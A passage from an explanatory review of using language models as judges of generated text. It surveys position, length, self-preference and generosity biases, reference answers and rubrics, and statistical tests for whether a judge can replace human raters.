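(The remaining outputs had the wrong format.)

Some of GPT-4's reversals may be noise, because the answers were so similar. But noise should favour the first and second answers about equally often. If noise accounts for all of the 5% in the last column, it also accounts for about 5% in the previous column, which leaves 25% of pairs where the order decided the verdict.

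GPT-4's explanations don't reveal its bias toward the answer it sees first. In one example about business etiquette in Japan, it described whichever answer came first as more detailed and covering a wider range of topics.

Position bias mostly affects comparisons between answers of similar quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% of pairs in maths and coding to 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities.

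Zheng and colleagues suspect that position bias comes from either the training data or the way these models process text. A standard language model works from left to right, so what it computes for the first answer can't depend on the second. Three of the six judges tested by Casu and colleagues were diffusion models, a newer type that can process text in both directions. Their verdicts stayed the same slightly more often when the order of the answers changed. This is weak evidence that processing direction matters, because two of the three work only partly in both directions. In the one pair of judges that shared an architecture, the diffusion model was no more robust across the nine biases in the study.

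Telling GPT-4 to avoid position bias doesn't help much. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues includes this instruction, and a shorter prompt without it lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65% to 62.5%. Adding three worked examples raised consistency to 77.5%, and the remaining reversals favored the two positions almost equally. But the longer prompts cost four times as much, and GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same.

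The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used for their agreement figures, is to judge every pair in both orders and count reversals as ties. This doubles the number of judgments, and reversals made up 35% of the pairs in this test. Another option is to choose the order at random for each pair, which requires only one judgment per pair. The bias then averages out over a large sample, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

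A third option is to average the judge's confidence over both orders, which keeps more of the information. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) did this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. If a judge gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, a mild preference instead of a tie. In their tests on news summaries, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

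Single ratings avoid the problem because the judge sees only one text at a time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, uses single ratings for this reason.

Newer judges seem less sensitive to order, although none of the studies covered here ran the 2023 test on them. The six judges that Casu and colleagues tested in 2026 kept at least 82% of their verdicts on average when the order changed. None was a GPT model, and the answer pairs were not chosen to be nearly identical, so the 82% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 65%. Some of the changes were also noise, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 116 of 438 pairs (26%) when it saw the same pair again in the same order.

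### Length

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information and put the new version before the original, which doubled the number of points.

GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases (21 of 23), and GPT-4 did in 8.7% (2 of 23). With so few answers, the 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 2% to 27%. The padding was also blatant, and a judge that detects a repeated list may still overrate an answer that is longer than it needs to be.

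GPT-4 Turbo appears to favor longer answers. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, gpt-4-1106-preview. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models, including the baseline, to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline's win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed.

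They then corrected for length with a regression, which predicts each verdict from three terms:

probability of a win = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off when the difference is large. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to 0 and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

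Suppose a model wins 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the length term contributes 0.61 to that total. Removing the length term leaves −0.20, a corrected win rate of 45%, so the model was ahead only because its answers were longer.

The correction had this effect on real models:

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Ordinary win rate, corrected | Gap between detailed and concise answers | Gap, corrected |
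| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 50.0% | 50.0% | 41.4 points | 9.7 points |
| gpt-4-0613 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 13.8 points | 12.2 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 25.3% | 15.2 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 19.3% | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |

Correcting for length nearly doubled the ordinary win rate of gpt-4-0613, because its answers were only a little over half as long as the baseline's. Across at least 25 models per benchmark (38 for AlpacaEval), the correction raised the rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but the correction doesn't seem to worsen agreement with the human votes.

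The correction looks more effective in the first row of the table than in the others. For the baseline model, the gap between concise and detailed answers fell from 41 points to 10. For gpt-4-0613 it fell only from 13.8 to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 5.4 to 6.2. The corrected win rates are higher, so these gaps are smaller relative to them, but they remain.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a detailed answer may explain more and a very short one may leave out something useful. The regression doesn't separate useful length from padding, so if a model's answers are long because they are thorough, the correction removes some deserved credit. Dubois and colleagues state that they assume users want to compare answers as if they had the same length. That seems reasonable for a chatbot leaderboard, but less so for a task such as writing a full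 report.

Researchers can use the same method to correct for other features, such as the presence of lists, by adding them to the regression. People who know that a model will grade their texts can exploit its biases, even if its grades closely match human ratings on ordinary texts.

In the tests by Casu and colleagues, the six judges again kept at least 82% of their verdicts on average when one answer became longer. They kept fewer when an answer gained a made-up citation (71%) or an emotional tone (72%). When a verdict changed, it moved away from the answer with the made-up citation 89% of the time and from the emotional one 97% of the time. Marking down a made-up citation is arguably correct, so that result may be weak evidence of bias.

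### Preference for text written by models

Liu and colleagues checked whether G-Eval with GPT-4 favours text written by a language model. They used news articles that had each been summarised by a freelance writer and by GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). They grouped the articles by whether people preferred the freelancer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or rated the two equally good.

GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the freelancers. The gaps were small, since all six averages fell between 3.75 and 4.

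One cause Liu and colleagues suggest is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, since the human judges' alpha was only 0.07. This weakens the result, because a group labelled "people preferred the freelancer" will contain many articles where other people would have chosen differently. But random human errors alone can't explain why GPT-3.5 scored higher in every group. Either its summaries were slightly better by GPT-4's criteria, or GPT-4 was biased towards them.

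The other suggested cause is that a model uses the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it judges. GPT-4 didn't write these summaries, but the researchers assume that GPT-3.5 writes in a similar way. If they are right, hiding the author's identity from the judge won't reduce the bias, because the judge responds to the text itself.

### Preference for a judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. The difference was 25% for Claude v1, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real.

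Panickssery and colleagues investigated whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of 2,000 news articles that also had human summaries. In one test, each model had to pick which of two summaries it had written. In another, it had to pick the better one.

GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own summaries. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, using summaries of 500 articles, raised their accuracy to over 90%. As a model got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them increased almost linearly.

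This is decent evidence that recognition and preference are linked, but it doesn't prove causation. A model might pick the more familiar text in both tests, without "recognising" anything in the second. Later work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* connects the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it. The link is less certain for GPT-4 because the researchers didn't train it in this way.

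A further test, which did include GPT-4, named the writer of each summary in the prompt but swapped the names. GPT-4 preferred the summary labeled with its own name on one of the two sets of articles, while the labels made no clear difference on the other.

A bigger gap in the study is that Panickssery and colleagues did not measure the quality of the summaries, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own because they were better. Their results partly address this. If both models judge the same quality and GPT-4 gives its own summaries, for example, a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own 30%. The actual figures added up to more than 100%, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary. They can't both be right about those articles, but the test doesn't show which is wrong.

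Other studies try to separate self-preference from quality by comparing several judges on the same answers. Dubois and colleagues had three judges evaluate the same models against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of gpt-4-0613 | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
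| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large rated itself 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo rated it. It also rated the other three models about 7 points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about 6 points look like self-preference. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Opus favoured itself by 8 or 9 points. Neither judge rated itself above GPT-4 Turbo, and Mistral Large also rated Claude 3 Opus above itself.

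Casu and colleagues ran a similar but larger test, in which six judges answered 150 prompts and then rated all the answers from 1 to 10. For each answer, the researchers predicted a judge's rating from the average rating by the other five, and measured how much extra the judge gave when the answer was its own. Judges gave their own answers an extra 0.38 points on average. The effect was positive for five of the six judges and largest for Gemma 4, at 0.82 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. But in other work that they cite, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones, so an average over subjects can hide self-preference within each.

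This method still can't detect a preference that all the judges share. If every judge scores model-written text too high, their average will be too high as well. Detecting such a shared bias requires human ratings or answers that a program can check.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compares a model judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, with fixed matching rules on 10,890 answers such as numbers, dates and names. Overall accuracy was 0.473 according to the judge and 0.468 under the rules, and the gap was below 0.01 for every type of answer. Marking such answers leaves little room for taste, so this result supports using a judge to check facts more than it supports using one to rate style. The overall figure could also hide a small bias towards one of the ten models that wrote the answers.

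The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models under test, or to average judges from several families. This removes most of a judge's bias toward its own text, but not a bias toward model-written text that the judges share. Reference answers can also help. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when its judges had a reference answer. Panickssery and colleagues suggest disguising a text's author, for example by rewording the text, although this can also change its quality.

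### Generosity

A generous judge gives higher scores than people do. In the most extreme case that Shen and colleagues report, gpt-4-0314 gave one SummEval system full marks for consistency on all 100 of its summaries. The experts' average for that system was 4.96 out of 5, so GPT-4's average was only 0.04 points higher. But GPT-4 didn't identify the few summaries with a flaw, and its correlation with the experts for that system is undefined because its scores didn't vary.

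The averages over all 12 systems show a clearer problem:

| Quality | Experts | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 3.35 | 4.35 | 2.52 |
| Consistency | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.06 |
| Fluency | 4.61 | 4.29 | 2.59 |
| Relevance | 3.72 | 4.65 | 3.68 |

GPT-4 rated coherence and relevance about a point higher than the experts did and fluency slightly lower, while its ratings for consistency were close to theirs. ChatGPT, given the same prompt, rated every quality lower than the experts did. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on the model and the quality being rated.

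GPT-4 was probably strict on fluency because it sometimes took off points for unrelated faults. In one case, it gave a one-sentence summary a 1 for fluency because the summary left out too much of the article. The cause of its generosity is less clear.

If a model judge always scores too high by the same amount, researchers can measure that amount on a sample rated by people and subtract it. Subtraction can't restore distinctions the judge never made, so if every text received a 5, the corrected scores would still be equal. The correction also fails when the bias varies between systems. GPT-4's coherence scores were 2.03 points above the experts' for Fast-abs-rl but 0.64 points below for GPT-2. Subtracting the average difference of one point would leave errors of about +1.0 and −1.6.

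The problem persists in recent judges. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters used a scale from 0 to 2 to score a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 and people gave 1.24, with a weighted kappa of only 0.14. For groundedness (whether the answer follows from the documents the chatbot retrieved), the averages were 1.67 and 1.63, and kappa was 0.40. GPT-5.4 may have agreed more with people on groundedness because its prompt included those documents, which don't always settle whether an answer is correct.

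### Answers the judge cannot check

A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it fails to detect the mistake, as GPT-4 did in 14 of 20 trials in Zheng and colleagues' maths test. The test used ten pairs of answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders.

In one example, the question asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. While judging these answers, GPT-4 correctly worked out the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When given the question by itself, it got $280. Seeing the wrong answer in the prompt had apparently led it to the same wrong total.

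Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem step by step before judging reduced the failures to 6 in 20. The improvement is limited because the chatbots' answers are still in the prompt while GPT-4 works. In one case it copied a chatbot's solution, including the mistake. Giving GPT-4 a reference solution that it had written beforehand, without seeing those answers, reduced the failures to 3 in 20.

If a judge writes its own reference answer to a question it can't solve, the reference will be wrong, and the judge may mark down correct answers for not matching it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studied this using questions on subjects such as finance and accounting, with model answers that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with people only on questions the judges could answer themselves. References written by experts fixed most of the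 problem.

A judge given a correct reference only has to compare an answer with it, which is easier than working out the answer itself. *Reference-Guided Verdict* reports that models could accurately judge answers to questions they had first got wrong themselves. References can also help when a task has no single right answer. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models write and edit text, removing the reference lowered the judge's performance more than removing any other part of its prompt. Without the reference, the judge agreed with people about which of two texts was better only 56% of the time on the task of writing a whole text.

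Experts can also write a list of specific points to check, called a rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), the judge decided whether an answer to a professional question met each point. GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with two experts, and the experts had a kappa of 0.589 with each other. The comparison is fair because no expert is measured against a standard that includes their own labels. But the rubric already listed what to check, and GPT-4.1 might do far worse if it had to decide for itself what a good answer should contain. Neither GPT-4.1 nor the experts would catch a mistake that the rubric doesn't cover.

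Legal exams are harder for model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the exam answers, its results differed substantially from the examiners'. A model that lacks the knowledge to pass an exam is unlikely to grade it well unless it is given the answers.

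References and rubrics therefore solve much of the problem, but people have to write them, which reduces the savings from using a model judge instead of paying experts. The savings are greatest when many models answer the same questions, because one reference can be used to judge all of their answers.

### Biases that agreement figures miss

A validation study can report the same alpha or rho for a judge with a serious bias as for one without it. Suppose a judge's scores for texts by ten equally good systems correlate with a person's at 0.43, with the same average and spread. Now the judge starts adding a bonus to every text from one of the systems:

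| Bonus for one system, in standard deviations | Pearson correlation | Interval alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

A bonus of one standard deviation is a large bias in favor of a system that is no better than the rest, but it lowers both figures by only 0.02. With 1,000 texts, the 95% interval for the correlation is about ±0.05, so a drop that small would go unnoticed. The drop is small because the bonus affects only a tenth of the texts, while the much larger random disagreement affects all of them. Rho changes in much the same way.

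A pooled correlation can hide a disagreement about which of two systems is better. GPT-4's coherence scores on SummEval had a pooled rho of 0.427, but GPT-4 rated Fast-abs-rl 1.4 points above GPT-2, while the experts rated it 1.25 points below. Anyone using GPT-4 to choose between those two systems would have picked the wrong one.

A mistake confined to a few items is just as easy to miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a maths error and the judge passes 14 of those 20, which matches the 70% failure rate that Zheng and colleagues found. If passes and fails are about equally common overall, those 14 mistakes lower alpha by less than 0.03, even though the judge misses most of the maths errors. Calculating agreement separately for each system and each type of question would expose both problems, if each group has enough human ratings.

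Biases that people share are harder to find, because they make agreement look better. Zheng and colleagues point out that position also affects human decisions. The developers of AlpacaEval at first didn't correct for length because the people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. (This isn't true of every panel. The SummEval crowdworkers' ratings had almost no relation to length.)

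Suppose length has nothing to do with quality but accounts for 10% of the variation in both a person's scores and a model judge's. It then contributes 0.10 to the correlation between them. If that correlation is 0.43, only 0.33 comes from other factors. Making the judge ignore length would lower its agreement with that person, even though its scores would measure quality better.

Human ratings alone can't reveal such a bias, but the tests in this section can. A researcher can show people the same answers in both orders, or with and without a repeated list, and see whether they make the same mistakes as the judge. If they do, correcting the judge to match their ratings will build the bias into it.

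## The argument that a judge can replace a human rater

Researchers usually validate a judge because they want to use it in place of people. Zheng and colleagues, for example, explored GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans". Few studies write out the reasoning behind this in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Human ratings are the right standard for the quality in question.
2. The judge agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other.
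3. This will also hold for the texts and systems still to be judged.
4. Average agreement is all that matters in a rater.

If all four are true, the judge can replace a person. Most validation studies provide evidence only on how well the judge agrees with people. The MT-Bench figures of 85% and 81% are evidence of this kind, as is a test in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In that test, GPT-4 agreed with people about summaries of forum posts roughly as often as people agreed with each other, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for them.

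### Human ratings as the standard

The main case against relying on human ratings comes from measurement theory, the social science of turning abstract ideas, such as democracy, into numbers. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that early studies of judges relied mostly on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an accepted one, in this case human ratings. This is good evidence only if the accepted measure is valid, and human ratings of generated text often have problems. A review of twenty years of these ratings found that researchers defined the same quality in different ways, or not at all, and gave raters vague instructions.

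Validation studies do not always give models the same task as the human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three that asked models to rate fluency on SummEval. One used its own definition and a three-point scale, another gave no definition, and the third kept the original definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", a word for a speech problem. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries at a time, while the models saw one or two. A correlation between these ratings shows that people and models respond to something in common, but it may not be fluency.

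Another way to check validity is to change the quality of a text and see whether the score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges this way with small edits. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the relevant quality alone, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered that quality. They often noticed when a claim became broader, but mostly missed it when a claim expressed stronger commitment. Such a judge could still agree well with human raters on a dataset whose texts differ more obviously.

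Human ratings can also be less accurate than the judge's. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 and crowdworkers looked for factual errors in 100 chatbot answers and agreed on 61% of them. The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77%. A study that used the crowdworkers as its standard would have counted those correct judgements as errors. If the same is true of all the disagreements, GPT-4 was about 21 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers (0.39 × (0.77 − 0.23)).

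A defender of judges can fairly reply that the human ratings don't have to be perfect, because a judge with the same flaws as the people it replaces gives scores that are no worse than theirs. But this doesn't show that either set of scores is valid. If the human ratings didn't measure fluency, the judge's probably don't either.

The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* shows that researchers haven't established the validity of judges, which is weaker than showing that judges are invalid. *LLJ Cards* (2026) tries to fill this gap with questions for researchers to answer about their judge, including exactly what they want it to measure. For factual accuracy, researchers can use carefully checked answers instead of ordinary human ratings. They can't do this for a quality like clarity, which depends on the reader, so the choice of human raters matters more.

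### The alternative annotator test

As the MT-Bench results showed, a judge can look better or worse than a person depending on whether the comparison is with one other person or with a majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison, in which the judge and a person both try to match the same group of other people. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

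1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, see whether the judge's rating or that person's is closer to the ratings of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. The judge beats the person if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
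5. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Here is how the second step works for four summaries when Person 1 is left out:

| Summary | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Judge | Closer to Persons 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Judge |
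| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Person 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Tie |

The judge is at least as close on three of the four summaries, and so is Person 1. Now suppose the three people are crowdworkers who each rate 100 summaries, so the allowance is 0.1:

| Left out | Judge closer | Tie | Person closer | Judge's share | Person's share, less 0.1 | Judge beats person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
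| Person 1 | 22 | 60 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Person 2 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Person 3 | 15 | 60 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |

The judge beats two of the three people and passes. Without the allowance it would beat none of them, because its leads over Persons 1 and 2 are small enough to be due to chance.

Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a typical person, which is a weaker claim than matching one. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts and enough items, a judge could beat an expert even if the expert was closer to the group on 25% of items and the judge on only 10%. The allowance is larger for experts because their ratings are the most expensive to collect, but mistakes on expert tasks can also do the most harm. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when it was above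 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05.

With the recommended allowances and no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each passed on six of ten datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Allowance | People beaten by GPT-4o | People beaten by GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | How climate articles frame the issue | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 0.1 | 90% | 50% |
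| CEBaB-S | Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in chatbot replies to queer youth | 0.2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | 0.15 | 69% | 92% |
| WAX | How two words are related | 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 0.1 | 20% | 16% |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | 0.15 | 0% | 67% |
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
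| SummEval | Four qualities of summaries | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Both models failed on MT-Bench and SummEval, the datasets that researchers have used most to argue for GPT-4 judges. The MT-Bench result is weak evidence against the models because the sample had only about two votes per item, so leaving out one person usually left one other to compare with. SummEval had three experts who each gave 6,400 ratings, and GPT-4o was at least as close to the other two experts as the left-out expert was only 48% of the time.

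The models did poorly on SummEval partly because they used the rating scale differently from the experts. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, while most of the models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Adding four rated examples to the prompt improved the results. In repeated samples of 100 ratings from three experts, GPT-4o mini then beat an average of 77% of the experts, and GPT-4o beat 28%.

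A judge can also pass the test by giving the most common score. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed the test for consistency because it gave 5s about as often as the experts did, although its SummEval scores overall correlated only 0.12 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and describe a weighted version of the test for unbalanced ratings.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) applies the test in a study of whether a two-hour workshop changed how pupils at a French middle school used chatbots. Each of 116 pupils answered six science problems, and GPT-4o marked the answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. Before that, people marked a random tenth of the answers, roughly 70. GPT-4o beat every human rater, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.752 with GPT-4o among the raters and 0.740 without it. GPT-4o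 also passed on a second task, rating chatbot responses to the prompts in the study, where alpha was 0.825 with it and 0.763 without it. The researchers had set the pass criteria in advance and used GPT-4o on the remaining data only after it met them.

### A version based on Krippendorff's alpha

The original test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *AltRA-Test* by using Krippendorff's alpha. They repeatedly draw a sample of items with three human ratings each, replace one of the three ratings with the judge's, and recalculate alpha. The judge passes if they can rule out that alpha falls by more than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha.

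If people agree at 0.43, the allowance is 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.057, so alpha can fall to about 0.37. Two of the three pairs of raters in the mixed panel include the judge. If everyone uses the labels about equally often, alpha for the whole panel is roughly the average over the three pairs, and the limit for the judge's alpha with one person is

(3 × 0.373 − 0.43)/2 = 0.34

With enough items, a judge only needs to be slightly above 0.34 to pass, even though the people agree with each other at 0.43.

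Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each case. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Newer models still fail often. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 datasets with at least one prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of 20.

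Some evidence suggests that passing reflects real accuracy. On one dataset of photographs with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Both tests support the premise that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, apart from the allowance. Both assume that human ratings are the right standard, so they don't support that premise. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with people. They also advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when it is below 0.1.

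### New texts and systems

A judge that agrees well with human raters on one set of texts may agree less on the next, especially if the first set came from weaker systems. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with people about the answers of an early model with severe faults, but not about how to rank models of similar quality. A validation study that included mostly weak answers would not have shown this disagreement.

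*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that models trained specifically as judges lost accuracy when they had learned from weaker models' responses and then graded stronger models' responses. In the maths data, this loss was larger than when judges trained on strong responses graded weak ones. GPT-4 is a general model without this training, so the effect may not be the same size. But the finding is another reason to doubt that a result on SummEval's systems from 2017 to 2019 applies to a chatbot from 2026.

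Human ratings can also change over time. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring crowdworkers, has declined despite attention checks and screening. Whether the rater is a person or a model, the best solution is to validate it on a random sample of the texts it will rate, as Clerc and colleagues did. The result then applies to the rest of those texts, within sampling error.

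The judge has to be tested against human raters again when the texts or the judge change substantially, which reduces the amount of human work it saves. Testing a judge on 100 items with three people rating each item takes 300 human ratings, as many as it would take for people to rate all the texts in a study of 300 texts with one rating each.

### Independent errors

Suppose three people each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

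0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three people each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and make their errors independently, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. A judge that always gets the same 80% right is as accurate as any one of them but less accurate than the majority, and running it more times doesn't help because it repeats the same errors.

So it matters how many people the judge replaces. If it replaces one of the three and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the majority is still right 90% of the time. If it replaces all three, accuracy falls to 80%. The alternative annotator test compares the judge with one person at a time, so a pass is not enough to justify replacing the whole panel.

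GPT-4o showed this pattern in a task that doesn't involve grading text. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) used a test that involves choosing the word that best describes the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 90% and people averaged 71%. But when the researchers took the most popular answer in groups of 5 to 90, groups of people scored higher than groups of GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups scored highest. Human groups had an advantage, though, if the answer key reflects what most people see in the photographs.

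A panel of different models might seem to solve the problem, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, label 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence implies another. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

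9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine panel members were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible answers. People's errors also overlap. Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for people across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A real human panel would therefore gain less than the example's rise from 80% to 90%, but people still seem to gain more from a vote than models do.

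Other studies found a similar overlap in judges' errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat every individual judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of judge, from another company, tended to make the same errors as language models.

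Adding a judge to a small human panel may be more useful. *ACORN* (2024) tested this on ratings of explanations for commonsense questions. Adding a model helped when there were one or two human raters, but with three or more it didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Even at best, it helped less than adding another person. However, this comparison favours people, because their own ratings were part of the standard used to judge them.

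Like alpha, average agreement doesn't show which way the disagreements go. In one comparison in *Direct Preference Optimization*, GPT-4 and people agreed on 79% of judgments, but people preferred the system's summary 43% of the time and GPT-4 only 32%, so the system looks worse when GPT-4 is the judge. If there were no ties, people preferred the summary and GPT-4 didn't in about 16% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 5%.

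An average can also hide disagreement with particular groups. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of chatbot safety ratings with raters from 13 demographic groups. Four models passed against all the ratings combined, but three of them failed against the ratings from Latinx raters alone.

The best defence of judges here is that many studies can afford only one human rating per text, so a judge wouldn't be replacing a panel. A judge that is right 90% of the time is also as accurate as the three people in the example combined, and probably costs far less. But this depends on the judge being more accurate than an individual person, and a test that makes an allowance for the judge's lower cost doesn't establish that.

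### Which human ratings a judge could replace

The case for replacement is strongest for raters who aren't experts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts on two grading tasks, using experts' scores as the standard. Three administrative assistants graded school essays after some training, and three research assistants with little background in biology graded answers to specialist biology questions.

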